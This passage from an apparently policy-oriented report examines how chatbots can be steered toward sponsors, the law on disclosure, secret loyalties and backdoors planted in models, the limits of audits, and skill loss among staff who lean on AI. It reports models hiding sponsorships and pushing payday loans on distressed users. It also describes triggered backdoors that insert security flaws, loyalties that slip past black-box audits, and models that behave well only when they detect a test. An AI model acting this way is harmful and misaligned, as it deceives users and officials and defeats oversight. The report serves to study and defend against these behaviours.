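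Participants seemed fairly content with their choices. When offered a dollar in place of the book, 30 to 39 per cent kept the book, with no clear difference between versions. After the researchers explained the steering, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasive versions and by about 1 point with the search page. It is reasonable to conclude that steering does little harm when people are choosing popular novels, since one may be about as enjoyable as another, but much less so when they are choosing suppliers for a national heating scheme.

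The researchers instructed the models to persuade, so the experiments show what is possible, not what any product does. If OpenAI keeps its promise, the advertisements beside ChatGPT's answers are closer to the versions that only placed sponsored books first, which hardly changed people's choices. A Sponsored Agent might be closer to the labelled persuasive version, depending on the sponsor's instructions. Salvi and colleagues also studied a single session with cheap books, and asked participants not to look them up elsewhere. An official with a procurement team would have more chances to notice a bad recommendation.

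### Sponsored flights and payday loans

A model can favour a sponsor without being told to persuade. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the role of assistant on a travel-booking site. The system prompt suggested giving priority to airlines that paid the site a commission, but left the decision to the model. A customer then asked for help choosing between a sponsored flight and a similar one at about half the price.

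Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83 per cent of runs, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent. Customers who seemed well off got the sponsored recommendation 64 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for those who seemed poor. Nobody has shown how models treat an official spending public money, but a ministry with a large budget could look like a rich customer.

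Customers often can't tell when a model is promoting a sponsor. This is a stronger objection than the promotion itself, because travel sites have always promoted their partners and a model that takes an operator's hint is doing what the operator asked. In another experiment, the customer asked to book a particular non-sponsoring airline, and GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 88 per cent of runs. When models brought one up, they did not disclose the sponsorship about 65 per cent of the time on average. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, times or stops, so a fact-checker would have found nothing wrong with these answers.

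When the researchers told the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in many cases over 90 per cent of the time. An operator who adds such an instruction should therefore check that it works.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 per cent of runs on average, ranging from 17 to 81 per cent. The OpenAI models averaged 53 per cent. In a further test with GPT-3.5, raising the customer's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 percentage points, while raising the site's commission from 1 to 20 per cent changed it by at most 7.

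Their difficulties are a useful warning for any office that plans its own test. An AI model judged the answers, and in the first attempt its word limit cut it off before it reached a verdict. The sponsored rate was 4.7 per cent, whereas the original results implied about 65. Even after the repairs, three AI judges scored the same replies at 47, 65 and 71 per cent. Someone in the office should read a sample of the answers before relying on a percentage.

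The worst result concerned payday loans, small short-term loans at very high interest. A user described being in financial distress to a model whose system prompt told it to promote three payday lenders. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted them in all 200 runs, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The scoring searched for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned against such loans would also have counted as promotion. Maier and colleagues read 30 replies and put the rate of such errors below 2 per cent, but a sample of 30 is too small to rule out a rate of about 10 per cent. Even at that rate, most of the replies counted would have promoted the loans. Wu and colleagues found that a newer model, GPT-5.1, recommended a harmful loan 71 per cent of the time.

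OpenAI allows approved companies in the United States to advertise personal loans in ChatGPT, but keeps advertisements out of conversations about serious financial hardship. This exclusion depends largely on how well its software recognises hardship that a user mentions only indirectly.

### What the steering costs, and a cheap defence

The flight experiment makes it possible to put a price on following the advice. Sponsored flights cost between $1,200 and $1,500 and the alternatives between $500 and $700, so the average gap was about $750. With a 46.9 per cent chance of a sponsored recommendation, the expected extra cost is

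0.469 × $750 ≈ $350

for each user who follows the advice. This assumes that an unsponsored assistant would always have recommended the cheaper flight. If users follow the advice only half the time, the cost falls to about $175. If the most generous of the three AI judges was right and the true rate is 71 per cent, it rises to about $530.

Maier and colleagues then added one short request to the customer's message, asking the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table before picking the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent in the ten open models, and from 53 per cent to none in 200 runs with the two OpenAI models. The expected cost falls from $350 to about $7.50. The new rate for the open models was below 2 per cent with each of the three AI judges, so the choice of judge hardly mattered here.

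The table probably accounts for only part of the reduction. A request to pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule and not discuss sponsorship, without asking for a table, reduced the rate to 2.4 per cent in the open models and 6.5 per cent in the OpenAI ones. Asking the model to drop its role and act as an independent adviser worked much less well, leaving rates of 20.1 and 16.5 per cent. Giving the model a definite rule for choosing seems to protect users better than asking it to be impartial.

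An office can adapt the request by setting its own criteria and asking the system to score every option against them before recommending anything. It should expect less than the 99 per cent success rate in the flight experiment, because the customer there cared mainly about price and both flights were already in the prompt. Scoring cannot help if the system leaves out the best supplier, and a vague criterion such as "quality of service" can leave room for the system to favour a sponsor. The researchers also did not try the request on the user in financial distress, who is unlikely to be comparing lenders calmly.

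### Disclosure rules and labels

Laws on paid advice usually require disclosure. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices. As Wu and colleagues explain, these include presenting a ranking as objective without disclosing that payment affected it. They think a chatbot that conceals a sponsorship could break this rule.

In the European Union, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires traders to clearly disclose paid advertisements and payments for a higher ranking in the search results they show consumers. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label each advertisement and identify who paid for it. It is less clear how far these rules apply to a chatbot's answers, because a recommendation in a conversation may not count as a search result, and the Digital Services Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads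 its users' content to the public. The AI Act requires providers to tell people that they are talking to a machine, but not who is paying for its recommendations.

Disclosure may not protect people much, even where the law clearly requires it. In the book experiments, a warning at the start and a label on every sponsored book reduced sponsored choices from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent. This drop could be due to chance, although the data are also compatible with a drop of about 12 points. The researchers ran the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but did not connect them with the chatbot's arguments. The labels identified the sponsored books but did not show that the chatbot was disparaging the others.

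The researchers conclude that labels are necessary but far from sufficient. They propose separating recommendations from commercial goals, having independent auditors inspect system prompts, or limiting the persuasive techniques that shopping agents may use. Inspecting system prompts would have exposed the steering in both the book and the flight experiments, because the experimenters had put it there. It would not expose a preference that a model acquired in training.

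These laws also protect governments less, because the EU directive protects consumers and a ministry buying software is not a consumer. Rules on paid ranking do not clearly cover a provider whose model favours the provider's own products, because nobody pays for the placement.

### Asking an AI system which AI system to buy

Suppose an official asks a chatbot which company should supply the ministry's AI tools, and the chatbot's provider is one of the bidders. A human consultant in that position would have to declare an interest. The choice may also bind the ministry for years.

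There is little direct evidence on whether models favour their own providers. The experiments on books, flights and loans did not test this, because none of the sponsors was the company that had made the model. There appears to be no published test in which an official asks an AI system which AI supplier to choose. A provider would want to win the contract, but its rivals could quickly run such a test and publish the results.

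An office can also run this test by writing several sets of realistic bids and rotating the suppliers' names among them, so that each name appears equally often on each bid. It then gives the same sets to systems from different providers. Suppose provider A's system picks A in 50 per cent of 200 sets, while the systems from B and C pick A in 32 per cent of their 400 combined choices. The difference of 18 points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 10 to 26, estimates how much A's system favours its own provider. The comparison with other systems matters because A may have a good reputation, which would lead all the systems to pick it more often.

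The result would not show why A's system favors A. The provider may have intended it, or the model may have learned it from a large amount of A's own documentation. Either way, for this purchase the office can replace the bidders' names with letters and remove product names and other identifying clues before any system reads the bids. It should also find out which company's model each AI product runs on, since a research assistant sold by an independent software firm may use a bidder's model.

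Rotating names cannot reveal that a system never mentions a particular supplier. To detect such omissions, the office can ask each system fifty times to list possible suppliers, without naming any, and compare the lists with its own market research. If it uses a chatbot to draft the tender, it should also check for requirements that only one company can meet, such as an unusual security certificate, because these would decide the contest before any bids arrived. A quick way to find them is to ask a rival's system which requirements would exclude its own provider, since a bias towards that provider would help it spot them.

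## Testing for hidden loyalties, and what an audit can rule out

Rotating the bidders' names can expose a system that favours one of them, but not one that favours someone who is not on the list, such as a party leader, a foreign government or a senior executive at the provider. If someone has trained a model to favour one of these outsiders, but only on the few questions that matter to that outsider, an office could use the model for years without noticing anything odd.

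### Slants, backdoors and secret loyalties

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, use the word "principal" for the person or body whose interests a secretly loyal model advances. They distinguish secret loyalties from open ones, such as a published rule that a model should promote its maker's products. Customers can object to a loyalty, or buy from someone else because of it, only if they know about it.

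Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compare secret loyalties with two simpler kinds of tampering. They worry least about a deliberate political slant, because ordinary evaluations detect it fairly easily. A backdoor is harder to find, because it has no effect until a particular trigger appears. The Foundation for American Innovation describes a 2024 experiment in which models wrote normal code when told the year was 2023, but inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. A model with a fully developed secret loyalty would need no trigger and would advance its principal's interests wherever it had the opportunity, by whatever means suited the situation.

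| | When it takes effect | What the model does | Example from the heat pump case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant | On most questions about the subject | Leans the same way each time | Prefers subsidies to regulation, whichever minister asks |
| Backdoor | When a fixed trigger appears | One fixed thing | Recommends a certain manufacturer if the file contains a certain project code |
| Secret loyalty | Whenever the principal would benefit | Whatever would help | Leaves a rival off one shortlist and plays down a safety complaint in another memo |

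Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper by Kwon and colleagues, describes two scales, one for how wide a range of situations triggers the behaviour and the other for how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. In an intermediate case, a model might act only on bills that affect one company but use its own judgement about how to help. A narrower range of situations makes a test question less likely to trigger the behaviour, and more varied actions are harder to recognise as a pattern.

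Forethought's summary also requires that someone caused the loyalty intentionally. The sponsored answers in the flight experiments were intentional too, but the operator knew about them.

### Grok and Elon Musk's opinions

The best-known case resembling a secret loyalty in a commercial product was discovered in July 2025, within days of Grok 4's release. Users noticed that when they asked the chatbot for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes looked up what Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, had said. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) credits the data scientist Jeremy Howard with documenting this first. In one answer about Israel and Palestine, 54 of Grok's 64 citations concerned Musk's views.

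Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behaviour at the first attempt by asking Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in that conflict. Its displayed reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it then answered "Israel". Another user reported that Grok had searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran more general searches and compared the arguments on both sides at length. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes similar searches for Musk's opinions on abortion and immigration, but none when someone asked about the best type of mango.

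Grok's system prompt did not mention Musk, and instructed the model to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. Willison guessed that the behaviour was unintended and arose because the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. On 15 July, xAI gave much the same explanation. It said that when users asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for the views of xAI or Musk to "align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis, not the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, and published the change. Two days earlier, according to The Decoder, the prompt had included a note that a fix to the underlying model was also "in the works".

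If xAI's explanation is right, this was not a secret loyalty, because nobody planted it. But it had the same effect on a user who read only the final answer. Outsiders caught it quickly because the model had to search for Musk's opinions and the product showed the searches. A model that had absorbed its owner's opinions in training could have given the same answers without searching. The added line is also a weak safeguard, since xAI can remove it as easily as it added it.

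### What auditors find with different kinds of access

In 2025, Marks and colleagues planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only ask the model questions failed, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Only one team was restricted to questions, so its failure might be partly due to bad luck. It is also unclear from the exercise whether the weights or the data helped the successful teams more.

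A larger study helps with the second problem. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. The models rarely admitted to these behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

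The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of investigations with ordinary chat and 58.0 per cent with the best tool, in which a second AI model wrote many varied prompts. Tools for examining the model's internal workings did worse than the best tool, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent. Some behaviours were also much easier to expose than others. Ordinary chat exposed a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. On the models hardest to audit, the best tools lost most of their advantage over chat.

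None of these tools searched the training data, which suggests the data may have mattered more than the weights in the 2025 exercise. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that black-box tests mostly missed planted loyalties, even when the auditors knew whom to suspect, but that monitoring the training data reliably identified the tampered examples.

The success rates in *AuditBench* may understate what a serious audit could achieve, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, working within a tight limit on length. Every model in the study had something hidden, so the results cannot show how often the same methods would wrongly flag a model with nothing hidden.

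Suppose an office puts the chance that its system has a hidden loyalty at 10 per cent, which is deliberately high. It commissions an audit that would find such a loyalty 58 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance becomes

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

An audit by ordinary chat would reduce the suspicion only to 6.7 per cent. Halving a suspicion is useful, but it falls far short of clearing the system. Repeating the same audit helps less than it would if each run were independent, because a method that has missed something once is likely to miss it again.

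| Access | What an auditor can find | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Favouritism that is frequent, or that benefits someone on the tester's list | Rare favouritism, or favouritism towards someone nobody suspected |
| Displayed reasoning and searches | Steps like Grok's searches for Musk's posts | Preferences that affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning |
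| Weights | Internal signs of a concealed goal | A great deal, because the tools are still unreliable |
| Training data | Examples that teach the model to favour someone | Anything removed from the records before the audit |
| Staff, records and earlier versions of the model | Who changed the model, when, and who approved it | Whatever the company withholds |

The last row matters because a model's replies don't show who had access to its training data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model learn too little, since many risks depend on the procedures and controls around it. The paper cites the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models, and says the problem arose well before outsiders usually test. Apollo Research does this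 kind of work and so has an interest in companies allowing more of it, but its argument is strong for secret loyalties.

Most offices have only the access described in the first row. They can still list the parties with the means or motive to plant a loyalty, such as the provider's owner, main investors and home government, and run a paired test on each. For example, an office might describe the same invented case of misconduct to the AI several times, changing only the accused, and ask how seriously an investigator should take it.

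Testing a long list of names makes false alarms likely. If the office tests 20 names and flags any result that would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The simplest solution is to retest any flagged name with fresh questions. A confirmed difference still needs explaining, because a person's past conduct can be a legitimate reason to take an accusation against them more seriously.

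### What a clean test rules out

Suppose an office tests a system in n independent trials and finds no bad answers. If the true rate of bad answers is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, or about 3. The 95 per cent upper limit on the rate of bad answers is therefore about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than this, the chance of a clean run would have been less than 5 per cent.

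After 3,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the rate of bad answers is 0.1 per cent. At that rate, an office that sends 30,000 messages a week, as the users of the British government's Redbox did, could receive 30 bad answers weekly.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Bad answers in 30,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3 |
| 90,000 | 0.0033% | 1 |

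These figures are upper limits, and the true number could well be zero. They also assume that the tester recognises every bad answer. Noticing only half of them is equivalent to running half as many trials, so the limit doubles to 6/n, or 60 bad answers a week after 3,000 trials. If the favouritism is subtle, a tester would probably notice fewer than half.

The calculation holds only if the trials resemble real use. Suppose a model gives a bad answer to every message about a bill that affects its provider, and to no others, and that one message in 10,000 is about such a bill. Even a test of 3,000 messages drawn at random from the office's work has a 74 per cent chance of containing none of them. In that case the office would find nothing wrong and correctly conclude that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is bad. But it would still get three bad answers a week, all of them about bills that affect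 the provider.

The office can do much better by using some of its trials to test situations where a loyalty would be useful to somebody. If it writes 300 varied questions about laws, contracts and investigations that affect the provider, and all the answers are sound, the upper limit on the rate of unsound answers to questions of that kind is 1 per cent. Asking one question 300 times would test only that question. The office can write such questions only for principals it has thought of.

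More trials offer little protection against a backdoor triggered by a phrase nobody would guess, because ten million ordinary questions might never include it. They also don't help much if the model can tell a test from real work and behaves well in the test. Drawing trials from the office's actual messages, with names and confidential details replaced, partly addresses this second problem by making the trials look less like a test. Even then, the limit applies only to the version of the system the office tested.

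### Who audits the auditor

Whoever runs the tests decides which loyalties to look for. A commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation argues that US executive agencies have strong reason to look for models that favour their developer or a foreign power, and the Pentagon also fears tampering by suppliers. But the agencies have no such reason to look for a model that favours the president or others in the executive branch. According to the commentary, every institution then able to evaluate the leading models for government use was part of the executive branch, and the evaluations were classified.

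The commentary's precedent for executive pressure comes from social media. During the pandemic, officials in the Biden White House pressed platforms to remove posts they considered misinformation, while raising the possibility of antitrust action and changes to the platforms' legal protection. Two courts concluded that this pressure was probably unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed their rulings because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. A government that wanted to influence what people read might prefer altering a model to removing posts, because the change would be much less visible.

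Testing can become a form of pressure, because an agency that examines how a model discusses the president can let the company know which answers it prefers.

The Foundation for American Innovation therefore wants Congress to set up an evaluator outside the executive branch. This could be part of the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or a new body with similar protection. It would have legal authority to test the models the government buys and the commercial products many offices use. It would report to Congress and publish its results where possible. Non-profit organisations could start testing the commercial products immediately.

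IAPS would rely on the executive instead. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that intelligence agencies test AI companies' security, that the national standards institute write voluntary security guidance, that the Department of Homeland Security arrange for threat information to be shared, and that the government's advanced research agencies fund better detection methods. These agencies have relevant expertise, and their help would probably be valuable against foreign intelligence services, but it would do little about a loyalty that the executive itself wanted.

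A legislative evaluator would also answer to politicians. If the president's party controls Congress, the majority may not want to discover that a model favours the president. Letting the opposition and outside researchers repeat the evaluation would reduce this problem, as it would with tests of neutrality.

The commentary also suggests that companies might welcome such an evaluator. A company under pressure to plant a loyalty could truthfully reply that it would be detected. At the success rates in *AuditBench*, that reply would exaggerate the chance of detection, but an official considering such a demand might be deterred by even a 58 per cent chance of exposure.

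### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, two leading providers began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic reasons that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, but that it can show the evidence to outsiders who then publish their conclusions.

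Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR employees have this access and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how much this can matter. Anthropic allowed METR to share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore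 know what kind of evidence is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already argued in September that such trust would be misplaced. In Gyges's view, METR has too few staff, and its only authority is what Anthropic chooses to give it and can take back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared the arrangement to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to ignore its findings, especially unfavourable ones, which friendship with Anthropic's staff would make METR less likely to publish.

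On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project that starts in early December and says its access is not "employee-like". Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, can examine selected models, internal evaluations and the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce accepts no payment and controls the text of its report, which cannot include results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI can request redactions of other non-public information, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

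Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under a condition quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research may not publish what OpenAI's employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may report the refusal. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but considers them a retreat from a pledge in September by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same level of access as employees.

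The scope of these assessments is a more important limitation for anyone worried about secret loyalties. Apollo Research is investigating whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions, which could expose a loyalty planted by a foreign intelligence service or a rogue employee. A loyalty that OpenAI's own leaders wanted would not count as working against the developer's intentions, so the assessors would find it only by accident or if they defined their task more broadly. An official who reads an assessor's report should check whether the assessor looked for loyalties, which version of the model they examined, whether they saw the training data and which conclusions rest on redacted evidence.

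### Defenders' advantages and the likelihood of the threat

Someone who wants to plant a loyalty faces several obstacles. The provider controls the training data, where tampering seems easiest to detect. Because a loyalty has to benefit somebody in particular, testers can start from a list of suspects, which Kwon and colleagues consider a useful starting point for defence. Banerjee and Aarne recommend four layers of protection: securing the company's computers against intruders, checking the training data, auditing the model, and monitoring its behaviour in use. If each layer had an even chance of stopping an attack, independently of the others, one attack in 16 would succeed.

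A loyalty also has to affect answers to be useful to the model's principal, and each affected answer gives someone a chance to notice. If that chance is one in 1,000, the loyalty has about a 5 per cent chance of staying hidden after 3,000 such answers, by the same arithmetic as for clean trials. A model with millions of users could produce that many in a day. The principal could avoid exposure by having the model act on the loyalty very rarely, but would then gain much less from it, unless those few occasions were decisive.

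These advantages are smaller in practice than in theory. Banerjee and Aarne consider all four defences seriously underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives alone will improve them. They also note that a small amount of harmful material is hard to find in an immense training dataset. Above all, most of the advantages belong to the provider. If the principal runs the company, the same person may control the data, the tests and the records of who changed what. The defence then depends mainly on employees willing to speak out and outsiders with enough access to notice a problem.

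Researchers who take the threat seriously disagree somewhat about how close it is. Banerjee and Aarne wrote early in 2026 that basic backdoors were already feasible, citing a security researcher who planted one in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 while working alone. They thought the models of the time lacked the intelligence, independence and awareness of their situation to scheme on someone's behalf, but might acquire them soon. Models have become much more capable since then, so this is now less reassuring. Kwon and colleagues call the threat "serious but addressable", and emphasise that researchers can already train simpler secret loyalties into openly available models and get them past black-box audits.

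These judgements come from people who work on the problem, but they concern what is possible and give little indication of how often anyone will attempt it. On present evidence, an ordinary memo is far more likely to contain an error or an argument slanted to suit its reader than to serve a hidden principal. The reason to test is that a hidden loyalty could do serious harm if it affected a law, an investigation or an election, and writing 300 questions about the people most likely to benefit takes an office little effort.

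## Checking whether people can still decide without the system

Most of the checks so far need someone in the office who can recognise a bad answer. Staff have to judge whether a brief leaves out an option, whether a changed conclusion is justified, and whether 300 answers about the provider are sound. People who can no longer do the work will do this badly. They also can't leave the supplier, because the work would stop without it. Skill loss differs from automation bias because someone who has lost the skill can't check an answer even when they try.

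Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, cites research showing that pilots' flying skills fade in automated cockpits when they seldom practise them, especially mental skills such as navigation and remembering procedures. Many officials could now stop practising their own skills too. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey covering several countries, 68 per cent of public sector workers had used generative AI at work. In the EU, 65 per cent used it but only 19 per cent said their organisation had adopted AI, so many managers probably don't know which skills their staff still exercise.

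### Three trials in which the assistant disappeared

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three trials with 1,222 people in total in the United States. They randomly assigned each person to work with an AI assistant or alone. In the first trial, participants were given 15 fraction problems, and one group had a GPT-5 assistant for the first 12. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant was then removed without warning, and both groups did the last three problems unaided. The session took about 13 minutes.

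The second trial repeated this with a better design, and the third used reading comprehension. The table shows the shares of the final, unaided problems that people solved and skipped.

| Trial | People assigned | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 354 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fractions, better design | 667 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
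| Reading comprehension | 201 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The first trial probably exaggerates the loss. The researchers removed anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could solve those problems by copying. They removed only 6 of the 191 people in the AI group, compared with 43 of the 163 who worked alone. The trial therefore compared nearly everyone in the AI group with the stronger three-quarters of the other group. If everyone they removed would have failed the three final problems, the solve rate among all those originally assigned would have been about 0.55 in both groups.

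In the second trial, participants first did three easy problems unaided, and the researchers used the results to remove about 12 per cent of one group and 13 per cent of the other. They also gave the people working alone a panel of worked examples, which they took away at the same point as the other group's assistant. The gap shrank to 0.06, which is still unlikely to be due to chance. Among people who had solved all three opening problems, the two groups scored 0.78 and 0.85.

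The reading trial was the smallest, but its task most resembles work in a ministry. In one of the final questions, an analyst finds that a new bus lane would slow most commuters in its first year, and two economists argue that such studies stop too soon. Participants had to choose how the economists would respond to the analyst.

A skipped problem counted as wrong, and in each trial the difference in skipping was about half as large as the difference in solving. Up to half of the loss may have come from people giving up sooner rather than being less able. Participants' pay did not depend on correct answers, so they had less reason to persist than an official whose memo goes to a minister. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of this research, also warns that a drop measured immediately after the help ends may reflect motivation or the change in conditions. Liu and colleagues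 did not retest anyone, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted even until the next day.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After the second trial, the people who had been given the assistant reported how they had used it. Those who mostly asked for answers (61 per cent) solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations (27 per cent) solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the 77 per cent solved by people who had worked alone.

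Because participants chose how to use the assistant, these results don't establish that answers do harm and hints don't. The remaining 12 per cent, who reported not using it at all, show how much this self-selection could matter. They had practised unaided, much like the group without an assistant, yet their solve rate was 0.89, which was 0.12 higher than that group's. The assistant can hardly explain this difference, which is as large as the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints. All these groups had done about equally well on the three opening problems, but those were too easy to reveal much about ability or determination.

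A field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students provides better evidence, because the researchers decided which kind of help was available. *When AI performs, what remains?* reports that unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor raised students' grades in mathematics practice by 48 per cent but lowered their exam performance by 17 per cent once they could no longer use it. According to Trattner, a version of the tutor designed to guide students through the problems largely avoided this harm. Giving hints instead of answers therefore seems to make a real difference, at least for people who are still learning.

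### Why a later experiment found no clear loss

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 704 adults in the United Kingdom solved fraction problems. They did ten practice problems, with or without access to an assistant, and then six new ones unaided. People with access to the ordinary assistant solved 62% of the new problems and people without access solved 65%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Nearly a third of those with access to the ordinary assistant never used it.

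This does not contradict the earlier result. With about 140 people in each of these two groups, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.11 to a gain of about 0.05. The loss of 0.06 in the better-designed American trial is well within that range.

The British experiment also differed in ways that would tend to reduce any loss. Its assistant offered guidance and gave a complete answer only when someone explicitly asked. Of the people with the ordinary assistant, 39 per cent ever asked for one, whereas 61 per cent of the Americans used theirs mainly for answers. The British participants knew that an unaided test was coming, while the Americans had heard only that the assistant would be missing for some problems. One of the three final problems in the American fraction trials also repeated a practice problem, which favoured people who had worked it out themselves. Maier and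 colleagues emphasise that people had to ask for complete answers, and the school experiment supports them, but neither study varied these features separately.

Some British participants also got a short note after each practice problem, describing how they had used the assistant and what this meant for their own practice. They asked for fewer complete answers and solved 67 per cent of the test problems, compared with 62 per cent for people who had the assistant without the notes. This only matched the results of people who had never had an assistant. The evidence for the improvement is fairly weak, because its 95 per cent interval just includes zero. Awarding fewer points to people who took more help made them use the assistant less but did not improve their test results. An office may therefore gain more from showing staff which parts of their work they hand over to an assistant than from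 limiting their access to it.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) found a subtler harm. The study asked 124 graduates to put six objects in order using five clues. Midway through the session, some could accept a small penalty to learn the position of one object, which is closer to a hint than to an answer. Afterwards, all the groups were equally accurate without help, but those whose help had carried the smallest penalty took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had received no help. People who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests made no clear difference. As with the hints, participants chose how hard to try, so this is only an association.

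People also scored higher on the puzzles with help than they did without it, so an office can't judge its staff's own abilities from memos they wrote with a chatbot.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports more favourable results. Once AI was removed, participants who had had access to it did not perform detectably worse than those who had never had it, and less-educated participants who had had access did slightly better. But the follow-up questions came immediately after the task and were about that task, so they may have tested what participants remembered more than what they had learned to do.

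### Experienced doctors

These experiments mostly show what happens when people are learning or refreshing a skill. Senior officials already have their skills, so the closest comparison is with experienced doctors. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

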